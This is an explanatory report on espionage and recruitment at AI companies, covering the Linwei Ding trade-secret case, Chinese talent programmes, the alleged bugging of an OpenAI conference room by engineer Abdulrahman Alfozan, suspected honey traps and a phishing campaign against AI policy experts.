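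She had a point about the rules, since hiding a second job from an employer is not theft. Her argument about the documents was weaker, because Google restricted them to staff who needed them and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. Trade secret law requires reasonable steps of this kind.

The jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers then asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. They also claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. At a hearing in April 2025, though, Chhabria had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

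### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding had intended to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded the files in spring 2023. All the evidence of that intention dated from months later.

The prosecutors gave two answers. Casey Boome argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to work with state bodies and had later carried out the plan. Priedeman said that Ding's download of the documents from his cloud account to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, which would put the theft and the evidence of intent in the same period. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a theft. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said prosecutors "could have cured it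 with a few sentences".

On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge did so because he had seen no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge said the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

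Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) concluded from the case that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A plan dating from May 2022 is hard to believe in if Ding spent the next year helping someone else's company and only then founded his own.

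The acquittal therefore resulted partly from how prosecutors presented the case. If they had charged the December download as a separate theft, they would have had evidence of Ding's intentions from the same month. They would still have had to address the judge's view that he wanted the government's money. Wanting to sell to a government is hard to separate from wanting to benefit it, because a customer usually benefits from what it buys. The appeal court may have to say more about the difference.

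### A motive without a spymaster

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* puts the legal distinction well: "A commercial recipient in China is not the government of China." Still, the government may have had some influence on Ding without knowing he existed. It had announced that it wanted AI computing infrastructure and offered support to people who brought expertise from abroad. A founder could expect investors to like a company that fitted those plans, and Ding's slides show that he did.

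The prospect of state support explains Ding's actions in late 2023 much better than it explains why he began copying files in May 2022, since nothing public shows that he was considering it then. The job at Rongshu, with its salary and shares, is a simpler explanation, although his first upload came before the first known email about the job. Founders have also stolen from employers in countries whose governments offered them no support.

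If Ding mainly wanted investment, a security team that looks only for contact with foreign officials would miss someone like him. The more useful signs in his case were commercial, including an undisclosed job, a company in the same line of work and a public pitch to investors. An employer can also look for these signs in employees of any nationality.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count alone had carried up to ten years. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today put the fine at $25,000.

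The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. If the appeal court decides that a rational jury could have inferred the necessary intent, it can restore the espionage verdict without a new trial. Ding would then face a new sentence.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, under a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require proof that the theft benefited a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake. China's commerce ministry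 said that the sanctions severely harmed the legitimate interests of Chinese businesses, and that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'".

The sanctions freeze the entities' property under American jurisdiction and prohibit nearly all transactions with them, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions. The list includes two of MiraclePlus's yuan funds. American start-ups are more likely to have taken MiraclePlus's money in dollars, perhaps from a different fund. But any other company in which the listed funds hold shares now has an investor that Americans may not deal with.

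## Job offers from China to AI researchers abroad

AI researchers who go to work in China usually do so openly, unlike Linwei Ding, who applied to a talent programme in Shanghai after copying Google's files. It is legal for them to accept an offer, resign and move. The offer may come from a Chinese company through a headhunter, or from a university that promises a laboratory, and the government often adds money. American officials worry that some recruits take secrets with them. They also worry about losing the recruits' skills, even though taking those abroad is legal.

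### What employers offer

Headhunters can find candidates easily because researchers sign their papers, list their employers online and meet at the same conferences. If a Chinese company wants someone who can train a model on thousands of chips, its headhunter looks up who has written about that, contacts them and arranges calls with the company. The headhunter then helps settle the terms and often earns a share of the recruit's first-year pay.

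AI specialists in China can now earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that a robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, though the advertisement doesn't show that anyone was paid that much. Companies can also offer senior positions. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

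The market for the most advanced skills is small. A recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. These companies poach researchers from each other as well as from abroad. Within a year, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds the company's main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

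### What the government adds

China has run national talent programmes since 2006, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Full-time recruits typically received a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, plus research funds and help with housing. A part-time track let professors keep their posts abroad and spend a few months a year in China. This track caused much of the later trouble, because two institutions could each believe they had paid for the same work.

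Chinese institutions stopped publicising the plan in 2018, when American investigators began looking into its members. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, under China's industry ministry, was offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home.

The table separates the usual parts of an offer by who provides them.

| What the recruit gets | Who provides it | What the recruit normally owes in return |
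|---|---|---|
| Salary, bonus and shares | The company or university | Work for that employer |
| Signing bonus from a national programme | Central government | Several years of work in China |
| Grant for young scientists from abroad, 1 million to 3 million yuan | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Leaving the foreign job and working full-time in China for at least three years |
| Settlement subsidy, such as the 1.6 million to 3 million yuan that Shenzhen's Peacock Plan long paid | City government | Working in the city |
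| K visa, available since October 2025 to young foreign science and technology graduates | Central government | Nothing to any employer, since applicants don't need a job offer |

Most of the people headhunters approach are Chinese citizens, who don't need a K visa to go home. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that special visas and grants have so far had limited success in attracting foreigners.

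Private and public money mix most often when an employer applies for subsidies on a recruit's behalf. An engineer might answer an advertisement from a private company in Shenzhen, negotiate only with its managers, and still sign a city government's subsidy form. The subsidy gives the city an interest in keeping her there, but it doesn't make her a government employee or entitle officials to see her work. Her contracts would show whether she had promised officials anything else.

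Private agencies also recruit for governments. In September 2024, Florida International University (FIU 2024) warned its staff about an email from a Shanghai company offering "services and funding options for high-level international talents and experts". FIU called the offer an example of a foreign talent recruitment programme but didn't say which government was behind it. The company may have been earning commission from a Chinese city or just looking for clients.

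FIU told staff that joining a talent programme is "not inherently illegal" but requires prior approval, and that joining a Chinese one can disqualify them from some federal funding. It bans them from taking part in "malign" programmes, which encourage or direct unethical or criminal behaviour. Under a 2022 American law, a Chinese programme can count as malign if, for example, it requires participants to transfer intellectual property without permission, recruit colleagues or conceal the contract. China's Foreign Ministry has said that the country's programmes resemble those that other countries use to attract talent.

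People disagree about how much the state's offers influence researchers. *Key Takeaways for “Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Problem”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses a physicist who went back to China after decades abroad. It argues that tangible inducements from Beijing play an outsized part in such moves, although people often cite patriotism or racial bias in the United States. That may be truer of professors, who depend on grants and laboratories, than of AI engineers, since a signing bonus of 5 million yuan is a quarter of what the best-paid specialists earn each year.

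### Who has gone back

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that three headhunters had helped more than 30 US-based AI researchers move to China in twelve months. In May the Wall Street Journal covered the return of Chinese researchers, and in June *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of them. Headhunters benefit from the impression that everyone is moving, so they may overstate their figures. But they also cannot know about everyone who found a job through a friend or a former professor.

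Yang Zhilin, who returned to China earlier after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much one returnee can matter. He founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups build on its Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the ten, two had founded start-ups, two had senior jobs at large technology companies and five were professors at leading universities.

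A University of Texas doctoral student gave KrASIA a higher estimate, saying that 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. One student's acquaintances are not a representative sample, but people finishing a doctorate now may well choose differently from those already established in 2019. SCCEI reports a slower change across science and engineering. More than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates.

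Other counts combine AI with the rest of science. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) says thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving, for reasons that include larger research budgets in China and a more hostile American foreign policy. Particle.news' *At Least 85 U.S.-Based Scientists Have Moved to China Since 2024* summarises a much narrower count of documented moves, in fields from AI to nuclear physics. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many people who train frontier models have left.

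### Thirty to one

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that about 30 Chinese AI researchers worked in the United States for every one who had moved the other way. This ratio can be consistent with a wave of returns, depending on who counts as having moved the other way.

The ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with the number of US-origin researchers working in China. It comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, and counted researchers as Chinese-origin if they had an undergraduate degree from China.

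A returnee with a first degree from China therefore never counts on the Chinese side. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so under this definition he counted on the American side while he was at Carnegie Mellon and counts on neither side now that he is back in China.

Such returns have little effect on the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China. The Carnegie Endowment's percentages imply that about 1,800 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample worked outside China. If 1,500 of them were in the United States and 50 US-origin researchers were in China, the ratio would be 30 to 1. If 30 of the 1,500 then returned to China, it would fall only to 29.4 to 1. If 30 US-origin researchers moved to China instead, it would fall to about 19 to 1.

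The ratio is also a snapshot, so a professor who left Beijing in 1995 counts as much as a student who left last year. The headhunters counted moves in one direction during one year, so both findings can easily be true.

The figures may even be consistent. Ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group left for China over six years, or a little under 2% a year. Carnegie sampled about 40% of the authors, so the assumed 1,500 would represent about 3,750 people. At the same rate, about 60 would leave for China each year, and three busy headhunters could plausibly have handled half of those moves. This estimate is very rough because it depends on ten people's decisions and not every recruit publishes at NeurIPS. Still, 30 moves in a year would not by themselves show that departures had accelerated.

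About 57% of the sample had first degrees from China and 13% from the United States, so if both groups were equally likely to move to the other country, more than four researchers would move to the United States for every one who moved to China. After adjusting for group size, a China-educated researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-educated one is to work in China. Some of the US-educated researchers in China may be Chinese citizens who went abroad for college and returned.

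Carnegie's ratio for 2022 was 46 to 1, but that edition used a much smaller sample, so a few more or fewer Americans in China could have changed the ratio a lot.

### The people who never left

China has gained more from keeping its graduates than from bringing researchers back. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The sample included nearly 6,000 of them, so the rise amounts to about 700 people. Some will have studied abroad and returned, but around three-fifths of China-educated researchers stayed in the country for further study, according to a separate analysis by The Economist reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Economist also found that nearly 70% remained in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

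In 2022, 46% of the researchers in Carnegie's study worked in the United States and 27% in China. By 2025, the US share had fallen to 34% and China's had risen to 41%.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and says people who never left are building China's frontier AI, citing DeepSeek, whose team had all studied in China. Yang is an exception. People who stayed can also have international careers. Kaiming He developed ResNet, a method that influenced most later AI models, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).

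NeurIPS papers are a poor way to track staff at frontier AI companies, though, because the companies publish little of their most valuable work. An engineer at OpenAI who knows how it trains its models may not have published anything for years. Carnegie could miss that engineer's move to Beijing, even if it mattered more than the moves of a dozen professors.

### Skill and secrets

Employees who join a competitor can keep using their general professional skills. Nearly all agreements that bar employees from working for rivals are unenforceable in California, where most American frontier AI companies are based. Under federal trade-secret law, courts cannot issue an injunction to stop someone from taking a job. They can restrict what the person does there, but only on evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, not merely because they know one.

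Suppose an engineer, Hu, leaves a Californian AI company for one in Hangzhou. She may use her programming ability, everything she has read in published papers and her general sense of when a training run is going wrong. She may not take a file listing her old employer's training settings. She also may not memorize the settings and type them out in Hangzhou, because a trade secret remains a trade secret when someone memorizes it.

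Failed experiments are harder to classify. Hu's old team spent months testing a promising way to save computing power and found that it didn't work. When her new manager proposes the same idea, she says she wouldn't bother. Any experienced engineer might give that advice, but hers draws on a secret experiment and spares her new employer from repeating it. The result may legally be a trade secret, yet her old employer would struggle to discover, let alone prove, that she had used it. A careful new employer would tell her in writing not to bring confidential material and might keep her off closely related work for a while.

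Hu's duty of confidentiality continues after she moves, but enforcing it becomes difficult. An American company would have to sue in China, or win in an American court and then try to collect from someone whose salary and savings are in Hangzhou. Prosecutors face a similar problem, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

A returnee's secrets also lose value over time. Training methods change quickly, and Hu no longer sees her old company's latest results. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* makes a related argument about scientists in general, that their return may not be in China's interest because China can also benefit from those who stay abroad. This is a useful correction to the idea that every departure is a disaster, but it fits AI engineers less well than professors, because a professor in California can discuss most of her work with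 colleagues in Beijing and an OpenAI employee may not.

### When an offer is a security matter

American companies also pay AI researchers a lot, so a high salary from a Chinese company is not in itself a sign of espionage. Security staff have more reason to worry when a recruiter won't identify the employer, or when an interviewer asks for unpublished results instead of evidence of ability. Another warning sign is an offer that requires the researcher to keep their current job and hide the new one, because they would still have access to their current employer's computers.

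The employer's links to the state also matter. Tencent is a private company, but Chinese authorities can compel it to assist them. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", from which it had just removed IDG Capital. Tencent called its listing a mistake. None of this made it illegal for Yao to work there. But since October 2022, American citizens and green-card holders have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at certain plants in China. That rule does not cover training a language model at Tencent.

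If security means staying ahead of China, a researcher's move there can be a loss even when it is honest. But the researchers who leave China for the United States must then be counted too. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that nobody can know what percentage of people are spying, but that it is "very difficult to imagine" that thefts could match what Chinese researchers contribute, which he put at a quarter to a third of American AI research. This comparison is reasonable for the country as a whole, but it offers less reassurance to a company that has lost its best unpublished method.

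### How American visas affect the choice

Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has kept out many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. The first Trump administration issued it on the grounds that Beijing was using some students to collect technology. It affects people who have not yet seen any American company's secrets, and some of those turned away will build their careers in China instead. The Carnegie Endowment lists tighter visa rules and better job prospects in China among the likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home. Damien Ma has since called for the proclamation's repeal in The Washington Post, according to 凤凰网.

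Researchers already in the United States can face years of uncertainty about their visas. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long renewal delays that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Graduates who find work usually need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The second Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for it in September 2025. An H-1B also ties its holder to a sponsoring employer, which makes it harder to start a company. Two of the ten researchers who went to China had founded a company there, compared with three of the 87 who stayed in the United States. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but researchers who want to start a company have a reason to do it in a country where they don't need a visa.

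The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues in a brief that restricting access risks weakening American research more than it harms China. It notes that Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. The argument is persuasive for AI, where a large share of the best students come from China, but it doesn't rule out refusing a visa to an applicant with close military ties.

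The restrictions also affect some people far more than others. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites a Singapore-based analyst, Li, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Someone like Yao can choose between OpenAI and Tencent, but a 22-year-old whose university appears on an American list may have only Chinese employers, such as Tencent and ByteDance, to choose from. Those companies would then not need to recruit that person from abroad.

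## Suspected spying on people at AI companies

According to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family tried to persuade Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, to come home and work on an AI project. Accepting such an offer would have been legal. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Alfozan for allegedly hiding a recording device in a room where OpenAI's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, and they have not said that any government was behind the recordings.

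The other suspected approaches that became public in late 2026 have not led to criminal charges. The suspicions rest mostly on the judgement of officials and security teams, and outsiders have seen little of their evidence.

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, 35, joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. According to his online profiles, he was an engineering lead on the company's platform for AI agents. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's specialists in finding hidden listening devices swept an executive conference room and discovered a recorder, as Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television.

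Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI determined that the recorder had been in the room since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it used its own AI models "to understand the device and where it had come from" and to identify the employee who planted it. OpenAI's statement did not explain how the models did this. The criminal complaint cites more conventional evidence. The room had no camera, but other cameras in the building had filmed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed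 a camera inside. On 5 October it filmed him entering and looking behind the television, but the recorder was no longer there. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

(Some later reports, including Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), describe the footage of 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the device. OpenAI had found it five days earlier.)

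The FBI also says that between 24 and 30 September Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to get help building a recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* lists topics including starting a recording when someone speaks, listening live through a web browser and encrypting the memory card. In the same week he allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of meetings with executives and outside partners.

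OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it could send out data in a way designed to evade monitoring. But the one in the FBI's photograph is branded Seeed Studio, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists and engineers. If the FBI is right about the chatbot, a capable engineer could have built the recorder in a few days without help from a spy service.

Alfozan kept his job until 9 October, the day of his arrest, because OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI. In the meantime the company suspended his network access, took back his equipment and placed him on leave. Forlini sees his return to the conference room on 5 October as a continued breakdown in security. This judgment may be a little harsh, because it is unclear which restrictions were in force by then and because the visit gave investigators their clearest footage.

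OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone would instead have picked up executives talking about methods and plans, and a competitor could learn a lot from an hour of frank conversation.

### What prosecutors have charged and what they have not

Federal wiretap law forbids deliberately using a device to record speech when the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the conversation contained secrets or that anyone else wanted to hear it. The law usually lets people record conversations they take part in, which helps explain why prosecutors stress that Alfozan recorded meetings he did not attend. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for each of Linwei Ding's theft counts.

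The table compares this offence with three others that people have associated with the case.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Have they charged Alfozan with it? | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | He deliberately used a device to record other people's private conversations | Yes | Camera footage, the recorders, audio files on his computer |
| Theft of trade secrets | He knowingly took a secret, meaning someone other than its owner to profit and knowing or intending that the owner would suffer | No | Prosecutors say many recordings include "discussions of what may be trade secrets" |
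| Economic espionage | He stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | No | Contacts with Saudi officials, but no sign that he offered them recordings |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | He acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | No | The same contacts, but no known instructions |

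Officials went well beyond the charge when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the US Attorney in San Francisco said his office would prosecute people who "seek to steal our technology". ABC News reported that the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings.

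Investigators have since found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, says dozens are of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If those dates are right, most of these recordings can't have come from a device installed on 28 September, so he must have had another way of making them. Focal News adds that at least one recording involves representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content.

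The transcripts suggest that he meant to use the recordings, or at least to be able to search them, but they don't indicate who the recordings were for. People who secretly record executives may want to sell the information, invest based on it, impress a future employer or win a dispute with their current one. Prosecutors say his intentions are still under investigation.

The same prosecutors' office previously charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The office alleged that the men had passed private information about Twitter users to Saudi officials. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged anything comparable about Alfozan.

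### The Saudi connection and the fight over bail

Most public information about Alfozan's contacts with Saudi Arabia comes from the argument over whether he would flee before his trial. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact on WhatsApp during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the royal family, whom they have not identified. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, says the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a forthcoming AI initiative. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan allegedly answered "100", meaning he agreed. He also exchanged messages with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry, and was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince among its partners. CNBC did not report any accusations against the prince.

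Alfozan had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October, on one-way tickets. After his arrest, his family left without him. Prosecutors say the Saudi government bought tickets for them, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the consulate would pay even $10 million and said the offer "seems like a blank check". On 19 October he refused bail, citing a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

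Governments often help citizens who get into trouble abroad, but they usually limit how much they will spend. The offer shows that Saudi officials badly wanted Alfozan out of jail. The reason could have been that he was a spy who might talk, that he was a talented engineer they were already trying to hire, or that his family had influential friends. Tse only had to decide whether the offer made Alfozan more likely to flee, and it plainly did. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

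Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind and set bail at $1 million. Alfozan had by then spent almost seven weeks in jail. His lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said before setting bail. Alfozan must put up $500,000, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

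The Jerusalem Post reported the decision as a finding that prosecutors had not proved he was spying on OpenAI. But a bail hearing doesn't decide guilt, and the judge's remark didn't affect the recording charge. The remark did fairly describe the evidence for a Saudi operation at that point.

On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, arguing that his Saudi contacts gave him as much reason to flee as before. His lawyer says he is complying with all the conditions of his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

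Prosecutors proved that Ding copied Google's files, but they couldn't convince the judge that he had the Chinese government in mind when he did it. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have messages between him and Saudi officials from before the alleged recordings, but nothing public shows that anyone in Riyadh asked for the recordings, received them or knew they existed.

### The engineer at the gym

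The Google engineer told The New York Times that a woman approached him at the gym in 2026 and said she came from a small Californian town near where he had grown up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. The encounter involved no device or theft, but he reported her to Google's security team and afterwards heard that she was most likely a spy.

The coincidence about the small Californian town is the most suspicious detail, because a spy might well look up a fact about the target's background and present it as a chance connection. But the coincidence could also be real. Nobody has published the reasons for thinking she was a spy, and if she was one, she might have worked for a company rather than a state.

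The Times published the story on 2 December as part of a wider investigation, which IANS summarised. Its reporters read court records and interviewed more than 20 people, including security experts, employees of the companies and former law enforcement officials. They concluded that AI companies face spying by China, Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors, and that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft. The range of sources makes the general picture credible, but people who work in security regularly see suspicious contacts and may overestimate how common they are, and former officials often want their old work to get more attention.

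A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected "honey-trap" incidents, in which someone uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate, and IANS gives no number of incidents. The increase could be from five to nine or from 200 to 390, which would mean very different levels of risk for an individual engineer.

The estimate also counts suspicions, which depend on how alert people are. If spies approach 40 employees of a company each year, ten might notice something odd and report it in the first year, and 20 in the next, after company-wide security training. Suspected incidents would double even though the number of approaches stayed the same. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all issued new advice to staff in 2026, so some of the reported increase may be due to greater alertness.

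The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Researchers go to conferences to meet people they don't know, so avoiding strangers there is hard. A more practical rule would be to talk freely about published work and report anyone who keeps bringing up unpublished work or seems to know too much about the researcher's private life.

Some companies also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would probably be illegal in California, which forbids employers to discriminate by sex or marital status. It is also doubtful that single men are more vulnerable, because married employees have more to fear from someone who threatens to reveal an affair.

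### Invitations from people who never sent them

The best-documented campaign of this kind in 2026 used email, and nearly all of its known targets worked on AI policy outside the companies. On 1 October the security firm Proofpoint published an account of a hacking group it calls TA419 and believes is aligned with China. Stan (2026) described the findings in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

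In February the hackers posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for comments on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

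These proposals worked because experts regularly get genuine ones. The hackers first sent an ordinary request, posing as a plausible person. Their later messages contained files with malicious software or links to websites that asked for a password, as a shared document might. An expert who entered it would have given the hackers access to private correspondence and drafts. The hackers could also have used the account to write to the expert's colleagues, who would have had even less reason to be suspicious.

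Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, says the organisations included think tanks and universities. Stan also lists law firms. One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre on technology and democracy. This suggested to Proofpoint that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not steal technology.

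Proofpoint based its attribution to China on the malicious software, the servers and the choice of targets. The software and servers are the stronger evidence if they match those from earlier attacks that investigators have traced, although hackers can share tools and rent the same servers. The choice of targets is weaker evidence because chip companies and several other governments, as well as Chinese officials, would like to know what Washington plans to do about export controls. Proofpoint also says it has seen the group attack American and Japanese organisations since at least 2025. The three kinds of evidence support each other, but they don't show which Chinese agency, if any, gave the orders. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

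An expert can easily detect this trick by contacting the supposed sender at an address or phone number found elsewhere. This check works less well against the fake consultancies described in the Five Eyes bulletin, because whoever answers the consultancy's phone is part of the deception.

### Nvidia's chief executive

The most prominent person in these allegations is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading supplier of the chips used to train AI models. According to The New York Times, he had an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies the allegation. On 1 December, Jensen Huang wrote to leaders of House committees that he did not believe she was a spy. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled his testimony for 3 December.

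Nvidia's board has ordered an independent investigation and says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised company secrets or national security information. It said this before the investigation had finished, and it has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and shareholders, so its statement doesn't settle the matter, though the public evidence doesn't contradict it. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) points out that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation would not alone show that anyone stole technology or evaded export controls. Investigators would need separate evidence of each, and policymakers who confuse these problems may burden the industry without making it safer.

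Jensen Huang's statement and the officials' belief could both be sincere, because someone deceived by an intelligence service would not know it. His denial is therefore weak evidence about her, though it is still relevant to whether he knowingly did anything wrong.

### How common approaches are

Nobody has published a count of approaches by suspected spies to people at AI companies. The nearest substitute comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American companies and universities with access to classified information. These organisations must report suspicious contacts. Employees tell a security officer about strange requests, the officer reports them to DCSA, and its analysts judge whether a foreign entity was probably after something sensitive.

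DCSA's last two annual reports contain these figures, as IANS gives them:

| | Previous report | 2026 report (fiscal 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contacts that organisations reported | About 32,000 | More than 22,000 | Down by nearly a third |
| Incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology | More than 2,700 | About 2,900 | Up by about 7% |
| Incidents per 100 reports | About 8 | About 13 | Up by more than half |

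The last row assumes that every incident came from one of that year's reports, which may not be quite true.

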